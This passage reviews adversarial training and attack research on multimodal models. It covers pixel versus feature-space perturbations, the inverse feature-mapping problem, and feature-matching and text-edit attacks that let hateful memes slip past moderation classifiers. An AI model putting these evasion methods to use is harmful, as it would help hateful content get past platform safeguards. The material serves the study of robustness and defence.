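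Weng and colleagues tested their method against a pixel attack that optimizes a separate image for each harmful request. The attack succeeded 84.0% of the time against the original LLaVA, 0.5% against the full version of their method trained on perturbed pixels, and 2.0% against the full version trained on perturbed vectors. Training on vectors can therefore protect against pixel attacks. In one of the simpler versions of the method, however, the attack succeeded 31.5% of the time after training on vectors, compared with 8.5% after training on pixels. They suspect that the vector-trained model had adapted too closely to particular patterns in its internal vectors.

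### More recent methods

Newer multimodal models mostly use whole-image encoders instead of object detectors, but researchers still train them with perturbed vectors. *E²AT* (2025) combines pixels and vectors. It works on the projector, the small network that converts an image encoder's output into vectors for the language model. The attack changes pixels to move the projector's output as far as possible from its output for the original image, and training then adjusts the projector to minimize that same distance:

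‖F(x_adv) − F(x)‖²

where *F* is the image encoder followed by the projector. Every altered vector in this method comes from an actual image, unlike in VILLA. *E²AT* reports that training the projector in this way improved robustness more than adversarial training of the image encoder did.

In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply a method close to VILLA's to models trained by reinforcement learning, where a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Such models often do worse when the instructions are reworded. During training, Tang and colleagues perturb the instruction's vectors within a fixed limit and leave the image and question unchanged. They also add a KL term that keeps the model's output close to its output for the original instruction.

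When the instructions were reworded, a model's average score on three sets of exam questions rose by 0.6 points with the full method and fell by 2.3 with standard training. But the perturbations may have contributed little. Tang and colleagues also trained the model on five different wordings and changed the reward, and with those two measures alone, rewording didn't change the score. They treat differences of less than 1.5 points as inconclusive. On the original instructions, the model scored 44.5 with the perturbations and 44.4 without them, so they had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy here.

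## Which feature changes a real image can produce

VILLA changes region vectors directly, but an attacker who uploads an image can change only the image from which the detector computes those vectors. Some changes to the vectors are impossible to produce this way, and others are very easy.

### The inverse feature-mapping problem

Spam filters and malware detectors have the same gap between an object and its features, and much of the theory comes from research on them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines the problem space as the set of objects themselves, such as images, programs or PDF files. A feature map turns each object into a vector of numbers, and the classifier receives only the vector. For a meme classifier with a frozen extractor, the feature map is the detector *g*.

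An attacker who knows that the vectors g(x) + η would fool the classifier still has to find an image that produces them. This is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it may have no solution, because some vectors don't correspond to any image. For example, the detector of Anderson and colleagues sets negative values to zero before averaging them into a region vector, so every entry is zero or higher. If η pushes an entry below zero, no image can produce the resulting vector, however much the attacker changes the pixels.

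The difficulty of the problem depends on the map from input to features. An attacker can follow the gradient through most of a detector back to the pixels, but the map from a program to its features usually has no usable gradient. The attacker then has to search, for instance by making random edits to the program and keeping those that lower the classifier's score.

Pierazzi and colleagues also require the altered object to be realistic, which they split into four constraints. The attacker can make only certain edits, which for an image means setting pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255. The edits must preserve what the object means or does, so malware must still run and a hateful meme must still be hateful. The result must look plausible to a person inspecting it. It must also survive automatic processing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study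 of attacks on malware detectors, still uses the same four constraints.

Meeting these constraints often changes more than the attacker intended. Someone who adds a function call to an Android app must also add its parameters and the code it depends on, which alter other features. These side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can help or spoil the attack. Overlapping boxes in a detector cause similar side effects.

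Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the object can exist only if some permitted feature change fools the classifier. If such a change exists and the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly, an attack is certain to exist. They give images as a domain where an attacker can do this, because each pixel can be set independently. But this applies only when the features are the pixels themselves, and an attacker may not be able to produce every permitted change to region features.

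### Reachable changes in two dimensions

The feature changes that an image can produce within a pixel budget ε form the reachable set:

R(x, ε) = { g(x + δ) − g(x) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ is a valid image }

Training on region features instead uses the ball of all changes η with ‖η‖ ≤ r. This ball can match the reachable set poorly, as a very small example shows.

Take an "image" with two pixel values and the feature map z = Ax, where A = diag(10, 0.1). The map multiplies the first value by 10 and the second by 0.1. With a pixel budget of 0.1 in Euclidean norm, the allowed pixel changes fill a disc of radius 0.1. The map stretches the disc in one direction and squashes it in the other, which gives the ellipse

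(Δz₁ / 1)² + (Δz₂ / 0.01)² ≤ 1

with half-axes of 10 × 0.1 = 1 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. (This ignores the limits on valid pixel values.)

A feature ball of radius 0.1 has the same area as the ellipse, but only about 13% of the ball lies inside the ellipse.

| Feature change | Pixel change needed | Length of the pixel change | Within the pixel budget? | Inside the feature ball? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
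| (0.08, 0.004) | (0.008, 0.04) | 0.041 | Yes | Yes |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| (0, 0.1) | (0, 1) | 1 | No | Yes |

Suppose a classifier changes its answer when the first feature rises by 0.5. No change within the feature ball fools it, so it would pass any test of robustness to those changes, but an attacker can fool it with half the pixel budget. Another classifier changes its answer when the second feature rises by 0.05. It fails the feature test, but no allowed image can fool it, because pixel changes within the budget can move that feature by only 0.01.

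So robustness inside a feature ball doesn't imply robustness inside a pixel ball, or vice versa. Enlarging the feature ball to radius 1 would cover the whole ellipse, but that ball has 100 times the ellipse's area. A classifier trained to resist every change in it may lose accuracy by defending against changes that no image can produce.

### A bound on the extractor's sensitivity

Robustness does carry over from features to pixels if there is a limit on how much the extractor can stretch a change. Suppose that for some number *K*, every allowed δ satisfies

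‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖

The reachable set then fits inside a feature ball of radius Kε. A classifier that withstands every feature change up to length *r* therefore withstands every pixel change up to r/K. In the example *K* is 10, so withstanding feature changes up to 0.1 guarantees robustness only to pixel changes up to 0.01, a tenth of the budget.

The reverse guarantee is harder to get because pixel changes would have to reach every point in the feature ball. In the example, they do so only up to a radius of 0.01. If an entry of a region vector is already zero, no image can lower it, so images cannot fill any ball around that vector, however small.

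For real networks, provable values of *K* tend to be uselessly large, as they were for AlexNet in the calculation by Szegedy and colleagues.

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) tried to base the size of the feature ball on real images. They attacked a network through its pixels, measured the largest change in each hidden layer, and scaled that layer's budget to the average of these changes. Networks adversarially trained on pixels were much easier to fool through their hidden layers than through their input, which Kumari and colleagues considered a weakness worth fixing. But real images determined only the size of the perturbations, not their direction, so some of the successful ones may be impossible to produce with any image.

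Training on these perturbations seemed to help anyway. On CIFAR-10, with a pixel budget of 8/255, a few extra rounds of this training raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 46.19% to 53.04%. Training with random noise in the same layer raised it only to 46.41%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, retested the network and reported 49.12%. In the same test, two networks with ordinary adversarial training scored 44.04% and 49.25%, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from perturbing the hidden layer.

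### When boxes appear and disappear

With the boxes held in place, a detector has some finite *K*. Once the boxes can change, it has none.

Suppose a system keeps the 36 highest-scoring boxes. The 36th covers a hand and scores 0.412, and the 37th covers a lamp and scores 0.411. A pixel change that lowers the hand's score by 0.002 swaps them, so the classifier receives the lamp's feature vector instead of the hand's. The size of this jump depends on how different the two vectors are, not on the size of the pixel change. A small pixel change can cause a similar jump by moving the overlap between two boxes across the non-maximum suppression threshold.

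Detectors are often close to such a threshold even without an attack. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, placed each COCO photograph on a black background in four positions, at most one pixel apart in each direction. Faster R-CNN had an mAP (at an overlap limit of 0.5) of 59.0 on the unshifted images. Choosing the worst position for each image lowered it to 55.7, and choosing the best raised it to 62.1. In one photograph, another detector labeled the same animal an elephant or a cow, depending on the shift. Blurring the feature maps before each reduction in resolution narrowed the gap between best and worst from 6.4 points to 4.6.

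Manfredi and Wang showed that moving a photograph by one pixel can change the boxes and labels a detector outputs. They did not measure region vectors, however, and such a shift can change individual pixel values by more than the usual limits allow.

The order of the boxes can change too, which makes feature changes awkward to measure. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Detection as Regression* that a detector returns a list of varying length in no particular order. Two lists with the same boxes in a different order can look completely different when compared row by row. Reordering is only a measurement problem for VisualBERT and UNITER, since neither marks the order of its boxes, but replacing a box does change their input.

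Chiang and colleagues found a way to limit a detector's output without needing a value for *K*. They run the detector on many noisy copies of an image, sort the boxes by location or score, group them by location or label, and take the median of each coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's L₂ budget is ε, the median on an attacked image must stay between two percentiles of the outputs for the original image:

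Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. When ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The guarantee covers the boxes and their labels. Chiang and colleagues didn't apply it to region vectors, and running a detector many times per image is expensive.

The feature changes that a real image can produce in a detector therefore form separate groups. One group lies around zero, where the boxes stay roughly the same, and the others correspond to different selections of boxes. VILLA keeps the boxes fixed, so it covers at most part of the group around zero.

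### Turning feature changes back into images

An attacker can also train a network to draw an image from the altered features. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, use an encoder, which turns an image into features, and a decoder, which turns features back into an image. The attack looks for the change *a*, from a permitted set 𝒜, that solves

maximize over a ∈ 𝒜: L( dec( a( enc(x) ) ), y )

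where *L* is the loss of the classifier under attack and *y* the correct label. The decoder has to be faithful: encoding the finished image again should give almost the features that the attacker intended. This is the inverse feature-mapping problem in another form, and Xu and colleagues handle it by penalizing the mismatch, both while they train the decoder and during the attack.

Pixel attacks are the special case of this formula in which the encoder and decoder leave their input unchanged and each permitted change adds some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

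In the main version, the encoder consists of the early layers of VGG-19, an image classifier. The attack alters only the mean and spread of each channel, which capture an image's style more than its content. If a channel has values *B* with mean μ, the new values are

B′ = s · (B − μ) + m · μ

and the attacker chooses *s* and *m* for each channel, usually between 1/1.5 and 1.5. A channel with the values 1, 2 and 6 has a mean of 3. With s = 1.5 and m = 1, it becomes 0, 1.5 and 7.5, which keeps the pattern but exaggerates it. The decoder learned to draw such changes from pairs of training images with the same label, by combining the content of one with the style of the other.

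This style attack defeated classifiers that had been adversarially trained on pixels. One CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 77.84% of clean images, 41.43% under PGD and 7.05% under the style attack. Encoding and decoding the images without changing their style left its accuracy at 77.35%, so poor reconstruction did not cause the drop. People given three seconds to pick the realistic image from a pair chose the altered one over the original 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

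In feature space, the style changes were about as long as those from PGD (43.4 and 41.7). In pixel space, the largest change was 0.27 of the full brightness range, compared with 0.03 for PGD. The classifier had never trained against pixel changes that large, so its failure is weak evidence about its robustness within the usual budget. Even the reconstructions without a style change altered some pixel values by 0.19.

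*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) limits this drift. It searches the compressed code that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses, and adds a penalty when the decoded image's pixels differ from the original's by more than a set limit. The resulting perturbations are smoother than those from ordinary pixel attacks and transfer well between classifiers.

A decoder for region features would have to generate one image that produces the chosen feature vector in each of dozens of overlapping boxes. An attacker can instead optimize the pixels until the detector outputs those vectors, as researchers did to attack hateful-meme classifiers.

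### Training on unrealistic examples

Training on feature changes that no real image can produce might still help against changes that real images can produce. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on text, network traffic and malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They did so because realistic examples can take much longer to make. A realistic altered malware file took 45.3 seconds, while PGD changed a feature vector in 0.002 seconds.

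For text, the unrealistic attack made typing errors in important words ("pKorly executed comedy"), and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms. The second task was to detect traffic from botnets, networks of hijacked computers. The realistic attack kept the features consistent, for example by changing the byte count along with the packet count. The unrealistic attack, PGD, ignored these dependencies. For malware, the realistic attack edited actual Windows programs and ran them to check that they still worked.

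The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack, in percent. For malware, the unrealistic training used PGD.

| Task and data | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Text: news topics | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
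| Botnet: Rbot | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

Training on unrealistic examples gave full protection against botnets, partial protection for text and practically none for malware. Using four times as many examples brought no further gain for text or malware. Another attack, MoEvA2, produced only vectors that satisfied the known rules of the malware features, but training on them gave 75.75%, slightly worse than no adversarial training.

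Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by the direction and size of the changes. The cosine similarity between unrealistic and realistic changes was 0.39 in the malware task and between 0.88 and 0.97 in the other tasks. In the malware task, the realistic changes were also far larger than the unrealistic ones.

This fits the malware result but doesn't explain why botnet detection did so much better than text. The similarity was 0.89 for film reviews and 0.88 for the Neris botnet, and the sizes of the changes matched better for the reviews. A more convincing reason is that both botnet attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port, while the synonym examples spread over a wider area than the typing errors did. The tasks also used different models and training procedures. In the malware task, PGD attacked a neural network, but the model trained on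 the resulting examples was a random forest, a collection of decision trees.

Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test images because they consider ordinary pixel changes realistic. Their question still applies to region features, where the unrealistic examples are vectors that no image produces. The time saved is smaller but still matters, since a training step that runs the detector takes roughly 60 times as long as one that starts from stored features, going by the running times that Jiang and colleagues measured. Whether the faster training protects against altered images should depend on whether its perturbations resemble the feature changes that altered images cause. Researchers could check this by attacking some images and comparing the resulting feature changes with the training perturbations, but Gan and colleagues did not.

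Other security studies are just as divided. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) found that training on feature changes protected PDF malware detectors that look at a file's content, but not those that look at its structure. The training also protected the structural detectors once the researchers held fixed the features that an attacker can't change without breaking the malware. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) is closer to VILLA because it trained classifiers to spot web addresses generated by malware using altered vectors that belong to no real address. This improved robustness to all but one of the attacks that turned altered vectors back into usable addresses.

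Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, argue for training only on changes that an attacker can make, because other training can waste effort or even weaken the model. They hardened part of a commercial antivirus program this way, and the success rate of their attack fell from about 100% to about 0% within a few rounds. That result applies to the edits they had listed in advance. Tong and colleagues had found that detectors trained on one realistic attack were fragile against others, while detectors trained on feature changes, with the essential features held fixed, resisted all the attacks they tried. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) instead proposes building robustness into the feature map, which for region features would mean a more robust object detector.

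### Tests on image classifiers

Xu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on several kinds of altered image and attacked each classifier in several ways. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better for the classifier. The color attack shifts the colors of the whole image, and the texture attack changes colors and textures.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Style attack | Color attack | Texture attack | PGD |
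|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 100 | 62.2 | 100 | 99.6 |
| On PGD | 78.1 | 94.0 | 65.1 | 78.8 | 44.2 |
| On texture changes | 76.9 | 95.7 | 69.9 | 66.2 | 62.5 |
| On style changes | 82.4 | 73.3 | 48.3 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

Protection from training carried over between PGD and the texture attack, but hardly at all between PGD and the style attack. When each method was tested against the attack it trained on, training on style changes also gave the least protection, though it ran for only a quarter as many rounds as the others.

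*Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) avoids the inverse problem by changing the internal code of a normalizing flow, a network that can run exactly backward, so every changed code corresponds to one image. CIFAR-10 classifiers adversarially trained on pixels lost more accuracy under attacks on this code than ordinary classifiers did. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) altered the internal features of an image generator. Adversarial training on pixels gave some protection against fine-grained changes, perhaps because these stay within or close to the pixel budget, but none against coarse ones.

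Adversarial training can also fail if it uses the wrong kind of pixel change. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, simulated patterned eyeglass frames on faces and stickers on stop signs. Classifiers adversarially trained on small changes to the whole image were right less than 40% of the time against strong eyeglass attacks and less than 50% against strong sticker attacks, though they did much better against the pixel attacks they had trained on. Wu and colleagues then trained classifiers on images with an adversarial rectangle pasted in, and these resisted both eyeglasses and stickers well. Covering part of the image in a similar way seems to have been enough, even though a rectangle of noise doesn't look like real glasses.

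In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for training on vectors. They note that some hidden states of a network are not produced by any input, and treat this as an advantage because training on such states might cover failures that developers have no examples of. They clipped the perturbed values to the range found in unperturbed data to keep them plausible.

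Casper and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, perturbing either the pixels or the last feature map, and tested them on 18 kinds of image attack not used in training. For any given accuracy on clean images, the most robust version was always one trained on perturbed features. Most versions trained on perturbed pixels became less robust to these attacks than the network was before fine-tuning. Part of the advantage of perturbing features may come from the choice of layer, since the researchers tried several and kept one that gave good accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

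This result may not carry over to training on region features from a frozen detector, even though the last feature map is close to the point where those features leave the detector. In a ResNet-50, only an averaging step and the output layer come after that map, so most of what the network learned was probably in the layers before it. In a frozen detector, those layers can't change.

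## Attacking hateful-meme classifiers through their region features

A pixel change fools a classifier that takes in region features only if it alters the detector's vectors in a way that changes the classifier's output. Researchers first used a similar attack on image-captioning models.

### Wrong captions in the right boxes

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, asked whether a model is safer if it locates objects before it describes them. With full access to the model, they attacked DenseCap, which proposes 1,000 boxes in an image, ranks them and writes a short caption for each.

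DenseCap's training loss has five terms, four for the boxes and one for the captions. Xu and colleagues used the same loss for the attack but replaced the correct captions. They paired every correct box Rᵢ with a single false caption *C* and minimized

L( x*, {(Rᵢ, C)} ) + λ · d(x*, x)

where x* is the altered image, d(x*, x) is its distance from the original, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The box terms hold the boxes in place while the caption term changes the words. In one altered photograph, DenseCap still drew boxes around the plates on a table, but it captioned them "a window on a building".

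The researchers counted an attack as a success if at least one of the five most confident captions resembled the false one. By this lenient measure, the attack succeeded for 99.65% of the pairings of five false captions with 1,000 images, and for 97.24% of the pairings of 1,000 captions with five images. Exact matches were rarer, but for three of the five captions paired with 1,000 images, DenseCap's most confident caption repeated the false one word for word in more than half of the images.

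Xu and colleagues also attacked MCB and N2NMN, two models that answer questions about images. Both compute attention weights over local features from a convolutional network, much like grid features, rather than over boxes. The attack produced a chosen wrong answer more than 94% of the time if that answer suited the question. If the answer was the wrong type, such as a number for a question about color, the attack succeeded only 7.8% of the time against MCB and 4.6% against N2NMN. In one example, the question was "What animal is next to the man?" and the target answer was "partly". MCB stopped giving the right answer and assigned every answer a probability below 5%, but it never gave the target.

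So the text can limit how much changing the image achieves. It probably protects a meme classifier less, because the classifier has only two possible answers and most captions are compatible with both. A classifier that relies mainly on the words could still be hard to fool through the image.

### Six meme classifiers

Ivan Evtimov's altered stop signs had failed to fool Faster R-CNN. Three years later, he worked with the detector again when he and a group at Facebook AI attacked six classifiers trained on the Hateful Memes dataset. The last column of the table gives the ranking score used in the public competition, where random guessing scores 0.5.

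| Classifier | Image features | How it combines image and text | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | Grid | Averages an image vector and a text vector | 59.8% | 0.65 |
| ConcatBERT | Grid | Joins an image vector and a text vector end to end | 58.8% | 0.66 |
| MMBT Grid | Grid | Transformer | 62.2% | 0.70 |
| MMBT Region | Region | Transformer | 63.2% | 0.70 |
| VisualBERT | Region | Transformer | 59.9% | 0.70 |
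| VisualBERT, extra pretraining | Region | Transformer | 59.3% | 0.68 |

Only the region classifiers relied on a frozen public extractor, Faster R-CNN. All six classifiers were weak, even by the standards of this dataset, on which Kiela and colleagues had reached 69.5% with a VisualBERT model.

Because the classifiers make so many errors anyway, Evtimov and colleagues counted only the memes that an attack flips:

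flip rate = (memes right before the attack and wrong after it) / (memes right before the attack)

If a classifier gets 600 of 1,000 memes right and an attack makes it misclassify 150 of those, the flip rate is 25%, because the 400 memes it already got wrong don't count. An attack that replaced the classifier's answers with coin tosses would flip about half of the correctly classified memes. An attack must therefore control the classifier's answers to reach a rate near 100%, while a rate near 50% might only mean that it has removed the information the classifier needs.

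All the image attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.1. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, that is about 25 brightness levels, roughly three times the usual limit of 8/255, and people could probably see the change. Evtimov and colleagues required that people still interpret each altered meme the same way, but they don't report testing this with people.

### Why gradients stop at the boxes

An attacker with full access to a grid classifier can run projected gradient descent by backpropagating from the wrong label to the pixels. This is harder with a region classifier because non-maximum suppression selects which boxes to keep. The attacker can compute how a pixel affects the vector of a current box, but the next gradient step may replace that box with another. Evtimov and colleagues therefore expected gradient descent to be unstable.

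They split the attack into two stages instead. The first stage ignores the detector. It keeps the meme's text *t* and its region vectors v₁ to vₙ as they are, puts one extra vector *u* in front of them, and adjusts *u* until the classifier *h* gives the wrong label:

minimize over u: L( h([u, v₁, …, vₙ], t), wrong label )

The second stage ignores the classifier. It looks for a pixel change that makes the detector *g* output *u* for every box:

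minimize over δ: Σᵢ ‖ g(x + δ)ᵢ − u ‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where g(x + δ)ᵢ is the vector for box *i*. Neither stage needs a gradient from the classifier's answer all the way back to the pixels.

However, the stages are poorly matched. The first tests *u* alongside the meme's ordinary vectors, while the second tries to turn all of those vectors into copies of *u*. Even if the second stage succeeded, the classifier would receive an input that the first stage never tested.

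The target *u* may also be unreachable, because the first objective doesn't restrict it to vectors that a detector can output. The attacker therefore faces the inverse feature-mapping problem. Even if some image does produce *u*, the attacker still has to make regions as different as a dog, a hand and a lamp all yield the same 2,048 numbers without exceeding the pixel budget.

### Matching the features of a harmless image

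Evtimov and colleagues designed a different attack for someone who has only the detector. It avoids the boxes by working one step earlier, on the detector's feature map. If two images have the same feature map, everything the detector computes afterward is also the same.

The attacker therefore needs a suitable image to imitate, and the dataset's benign confounders provide one. For a hateful meme with image *x*, take the image x_b from a harmless meme with the same text, and solve

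minimize over δ: ‖ m(x + δ) − m(x_b) ‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where *m* is the part of the detector that ends at the feature map. Every operation in *m* has a usable gradient. In the example of the skunk and the roses, a person would still see a skunk, but the feature map would move toward that of the roses. With a perfect match, the classifier would receive exactly the input that it gets for the harmless meme. The attacker doesn't need the classifier's weights or its answers, and can also run the attack in reverse to make a harmless meme look hateful.

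A perfect match is unlikely within the budget, since the two pictures may have nothing in common. But the target, unlike *u*, comes from a real image.

In *Mimic and Fool*, Chaturvedi and Garain (2019) had already imitated features, without using boxes. They searched for an image with nearly the same features as another, so that any model built on those features would treat the two alike. The attack needed only the feature extractor, and it succeeded 74.0% and 81.0% of the time against two captioning models and 87.1% of the time against N2NMN.

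### What each attacker achieved

The table gives average flip rates for the five attackers, all of whom changed only the image.

| What the attacker has | Aim of the attack | Memes flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole classifier, grid features | Wrong label | 98% |
| The whole classifier, region features | Wrong label, in two stages | 24% |
| The training dataset | Wrong label from a similar classifier | 44% |
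| The feature extractor (region features only) | Feature map of an image with the same text and the opposite label | 45% |
| Unrelated public vision models | Changed feature maps in five such models at once | 12–17% |
| No machine-learning knowledge | Random noise of the same size | 5–8% |

The 24% is easy to miss because it appears only in an appendix. The main text first presents the 98% as the general result for full access, and only later ties it to grid features. According to a footnote to the first passage, the attack did not reach 100% on region-feature models, which suggests that it did on some or all of the grid-feature models. Evtimov and colleagues gave the same figures in the paper's 2021 workshop version.

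Random noise of the same size flipped few memes, so the attacks did not work merely by making the pictures harder to recognize. Attacks made on unrelated vision models succeeded only about twice as often as noise, which fits the weak transfer that Xie and colleagues found between detectors with different backbones.

### A weak attack, not a robust classifier

The 24% figure for full access measures the success of the two-stage method, and Evtimov and colleagues call it a lower bound on what a full-access attacker could achieve. An attacker who had only the detector flipped 45% of memes. An attacker with the whole classifier also has the detector, so they could use the same feature-matching attack and do at least as well. The full-access figures therefore don't establish that region features make a classifier about four times as hard to fool as grid features do.

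The two rates come from different sets of memes, so the gap between them may be smaller than it looks. Feature matching needs a counterpart with the same text and the opposite label, and only 483 memes in the test set had one. The image determines the correct label for these memes, which may make their classifications easier to flip by changing the image. The argument still holds for the 483 memes, where an attacker with full access can do at least as well as one with access only to the detector.

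Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this pattern among the warning signs of an unreliable test. If attackers who know less do better, the gradients used by those who know more are probably misleading. They examined nine defenses from one conference that were said to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. They also note that a design can break gradients unintentionally. Non-maximum suppression, which is meant to remove duplicate boxes, is an example.

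When a step has no usable gradient, they run it normally in the forward pass but use a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. The approximate gradient usually points in a useful direction, but it is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations.

An even simpler approach worked against object detectors. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) ran Faster R-CNN to select boxes, treated those boxes as fixed, as an approximation, while computing one step of the attack, then ran it again to select new ones. In photographs of a printed stop sign from many distances and angles, the detector labeled the sign a person 87% of the time. The changes to the sign were visible, and the attack targeted the detector's own labels. Gradient-based attacks had also changed DenseCap's captions, even though DenseCap selects boxes too.

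A full-access attack on a meme classifier could treat the boxes the same way and follow the gradient from the classifier's output through the region vectors to the pixels. Evtimov and colleagues thought stronger attacks probably existed but left them out of scope. Nobody seems to have published such a test on hateful memes since, so the robustness of these classifiers to a full-access attacker is unknown, though it is lower than the 24% flip rate implies.

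### How far feature matching can go

The 45% may understate how well the attack controlled the features. Both memes have the same text, so if the attack perfectly reproduced the features of the counterpart image, the classifier would give the same answer that it gives to the counterpart. The answer would flip only if the classifier gives the two unaltered memes different answers.

Two hypothetical classifiers each label 120 of 200 memes correctly. The memes form 100 pairs, and the two memes in each pair have the same text but opposite labels.

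| | Both memes right | One right | Neither right | Correct memes flipped by a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that often uses the image | 40 pairs | 40 pairs | 20 pairs | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| Classifier that relies mostly on the text | 25 pairs | 70 pairs | 5 pairs | 50 of 120 (42%) |

When the classifier gets only one answer in a pair right, it has given the same answer to both, presumably because it relied on the words, and swapping the image features changes nothing. A flip rate of 45% could therefore come from a nearly perfect match on a classifier that mostly ignores the image, or from a rough match on one that uses the image well. Evtimov and colleagues don't report how many pairs their classifiers got entirely right, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

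A better classifier would therefore be easier to fool in this way. If it classified every pair correctly, a perfect match would flip its answer on every meme.

The appendix gives the 45% success rate as a proportion of the 483 memes, but it doesn't make clear whether these include memes that the classifier already got wrong. If they do, and the classifiers classified about 60% of the memes correctly, the attack flipped about 75% of those correct classifications.

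Evtimov and colleagues also use a single rate to cover both making hateful memes pass as harmless and making harmless memes pass as hateful. Someone who wants to post hateful memes cares only about the first, and the attack may work better or worse in that direction than in the other.

### Changing the text as well

The person who posts a meme also controls its text. Evtimov and colleagues tried emojis, unusual fonts, wrong letters, typing errors and split words. Text can't be changed in small continuous steps along a gradient, so the guided version of the attack tries many small edits, keeps those that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and repeats the process from those.

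These edits flipped the classifier's prediction on 25% to 30% of correctly classified memes when guided by the classifier under attack, and on 16% to 19% when guided by a similar classifier trained on the same data. Random edits with the same limit on their extent flipped 9% to 15%. Heavy random edits, which made the text unreadable, flipped about as many as the edits guided by the classifier under attack. But they violate the requirement that the meme keep its meaning, so they only show the effect of removing the text.

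Changing the image worked better than changing the text, even though Evtimov and colleagues describe the classifiers as heavily dependent on text. An image attack can adjust hundreds of thousands of numbers in tiny steps, while a caption has only a few dozen characters, most of which have to stay legible. An input can therefore be easier to exploit even if the classifier relies on it less.

The strongest attacks with partial knowledge changed both the image and the text. An attacker with the training dataset flipped ConcatBERT's decision on 73% of the memes it had classified correctly, and MMBT Grid's on 67%. Averaged over several classifiers, the image attack alone flips 44% and the text attack alone 19%, so together they should flip about 55% if they work independently. The higher rates hint that the two changes reinforce each other, but they come from the two most vulnerable classifiers.

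Evtimov and colleagues suggest that combining image and text before the last stage of the classifier may make it more vulnerable to attacks on both at once, at least with grid features. How the classifier combined them made little difference when only the image or only the text was attacked. The evidence for both patterns is weak because there were so few classifiers of each type. They did not test an attack on both by someone with access only to the detector, because the detector is no use for attacking the text.

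### What a public extractor gives away

An attacker with partial knowledge did about equally well against both types of classifier, 44% with access to the training dataset and 45% with access to the detector. Evtimov and colleagues conclude that region-feature classifiers are still more at risk in practice, because the detector is public and a platform's training data usually isn't.

In the experiment, though, the feature-matching attack took its target images from the dataset, which was also public. An attacker on a real platform would have to find a target image without it. This shouldn't be hard for someone who wrote the meme, since they only need to think of a picture that would make the same words harmless, but how well such a target would work is untested.

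Earlier research had identified the public component as the weak point. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019) described an attack on a company's classifier that needs only the public network it was built from, and named face and fingerprint recognition as possible targets. In *Headless Horseman* (2020), Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues tested a similar situation by freezing a network pretrained on ImageNet and training only a new output layer for CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the pretrained network but not the new layer, the data or even the number of labels. The attack instead targeted the network's original ImageNet labels, which raised the new classifier's error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%.

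An attacker could achieve about half of that increase without any knowledge, because random noise of the same size raised the error rate to 44.38%. Even so, Abdelkader and colleagues advise against using public pretrained networks in sensitive applications without adequate precautions.

Fine-tuning the extractor slightly may not be enough protection. Feature matching targets the feature map, which comes before the one layer that Kiela and colleagues fine-tuned, so an exact match would work just as well against the fine-tuned extractor. Retraining the whole detector in private would be better, because the attacker would no longer have the right weights. But perturbations often transfer between detectors that share a backbone, so using a common one would still help the attacker. Evtimov and colleagues recommend making the feature extraction more robust.

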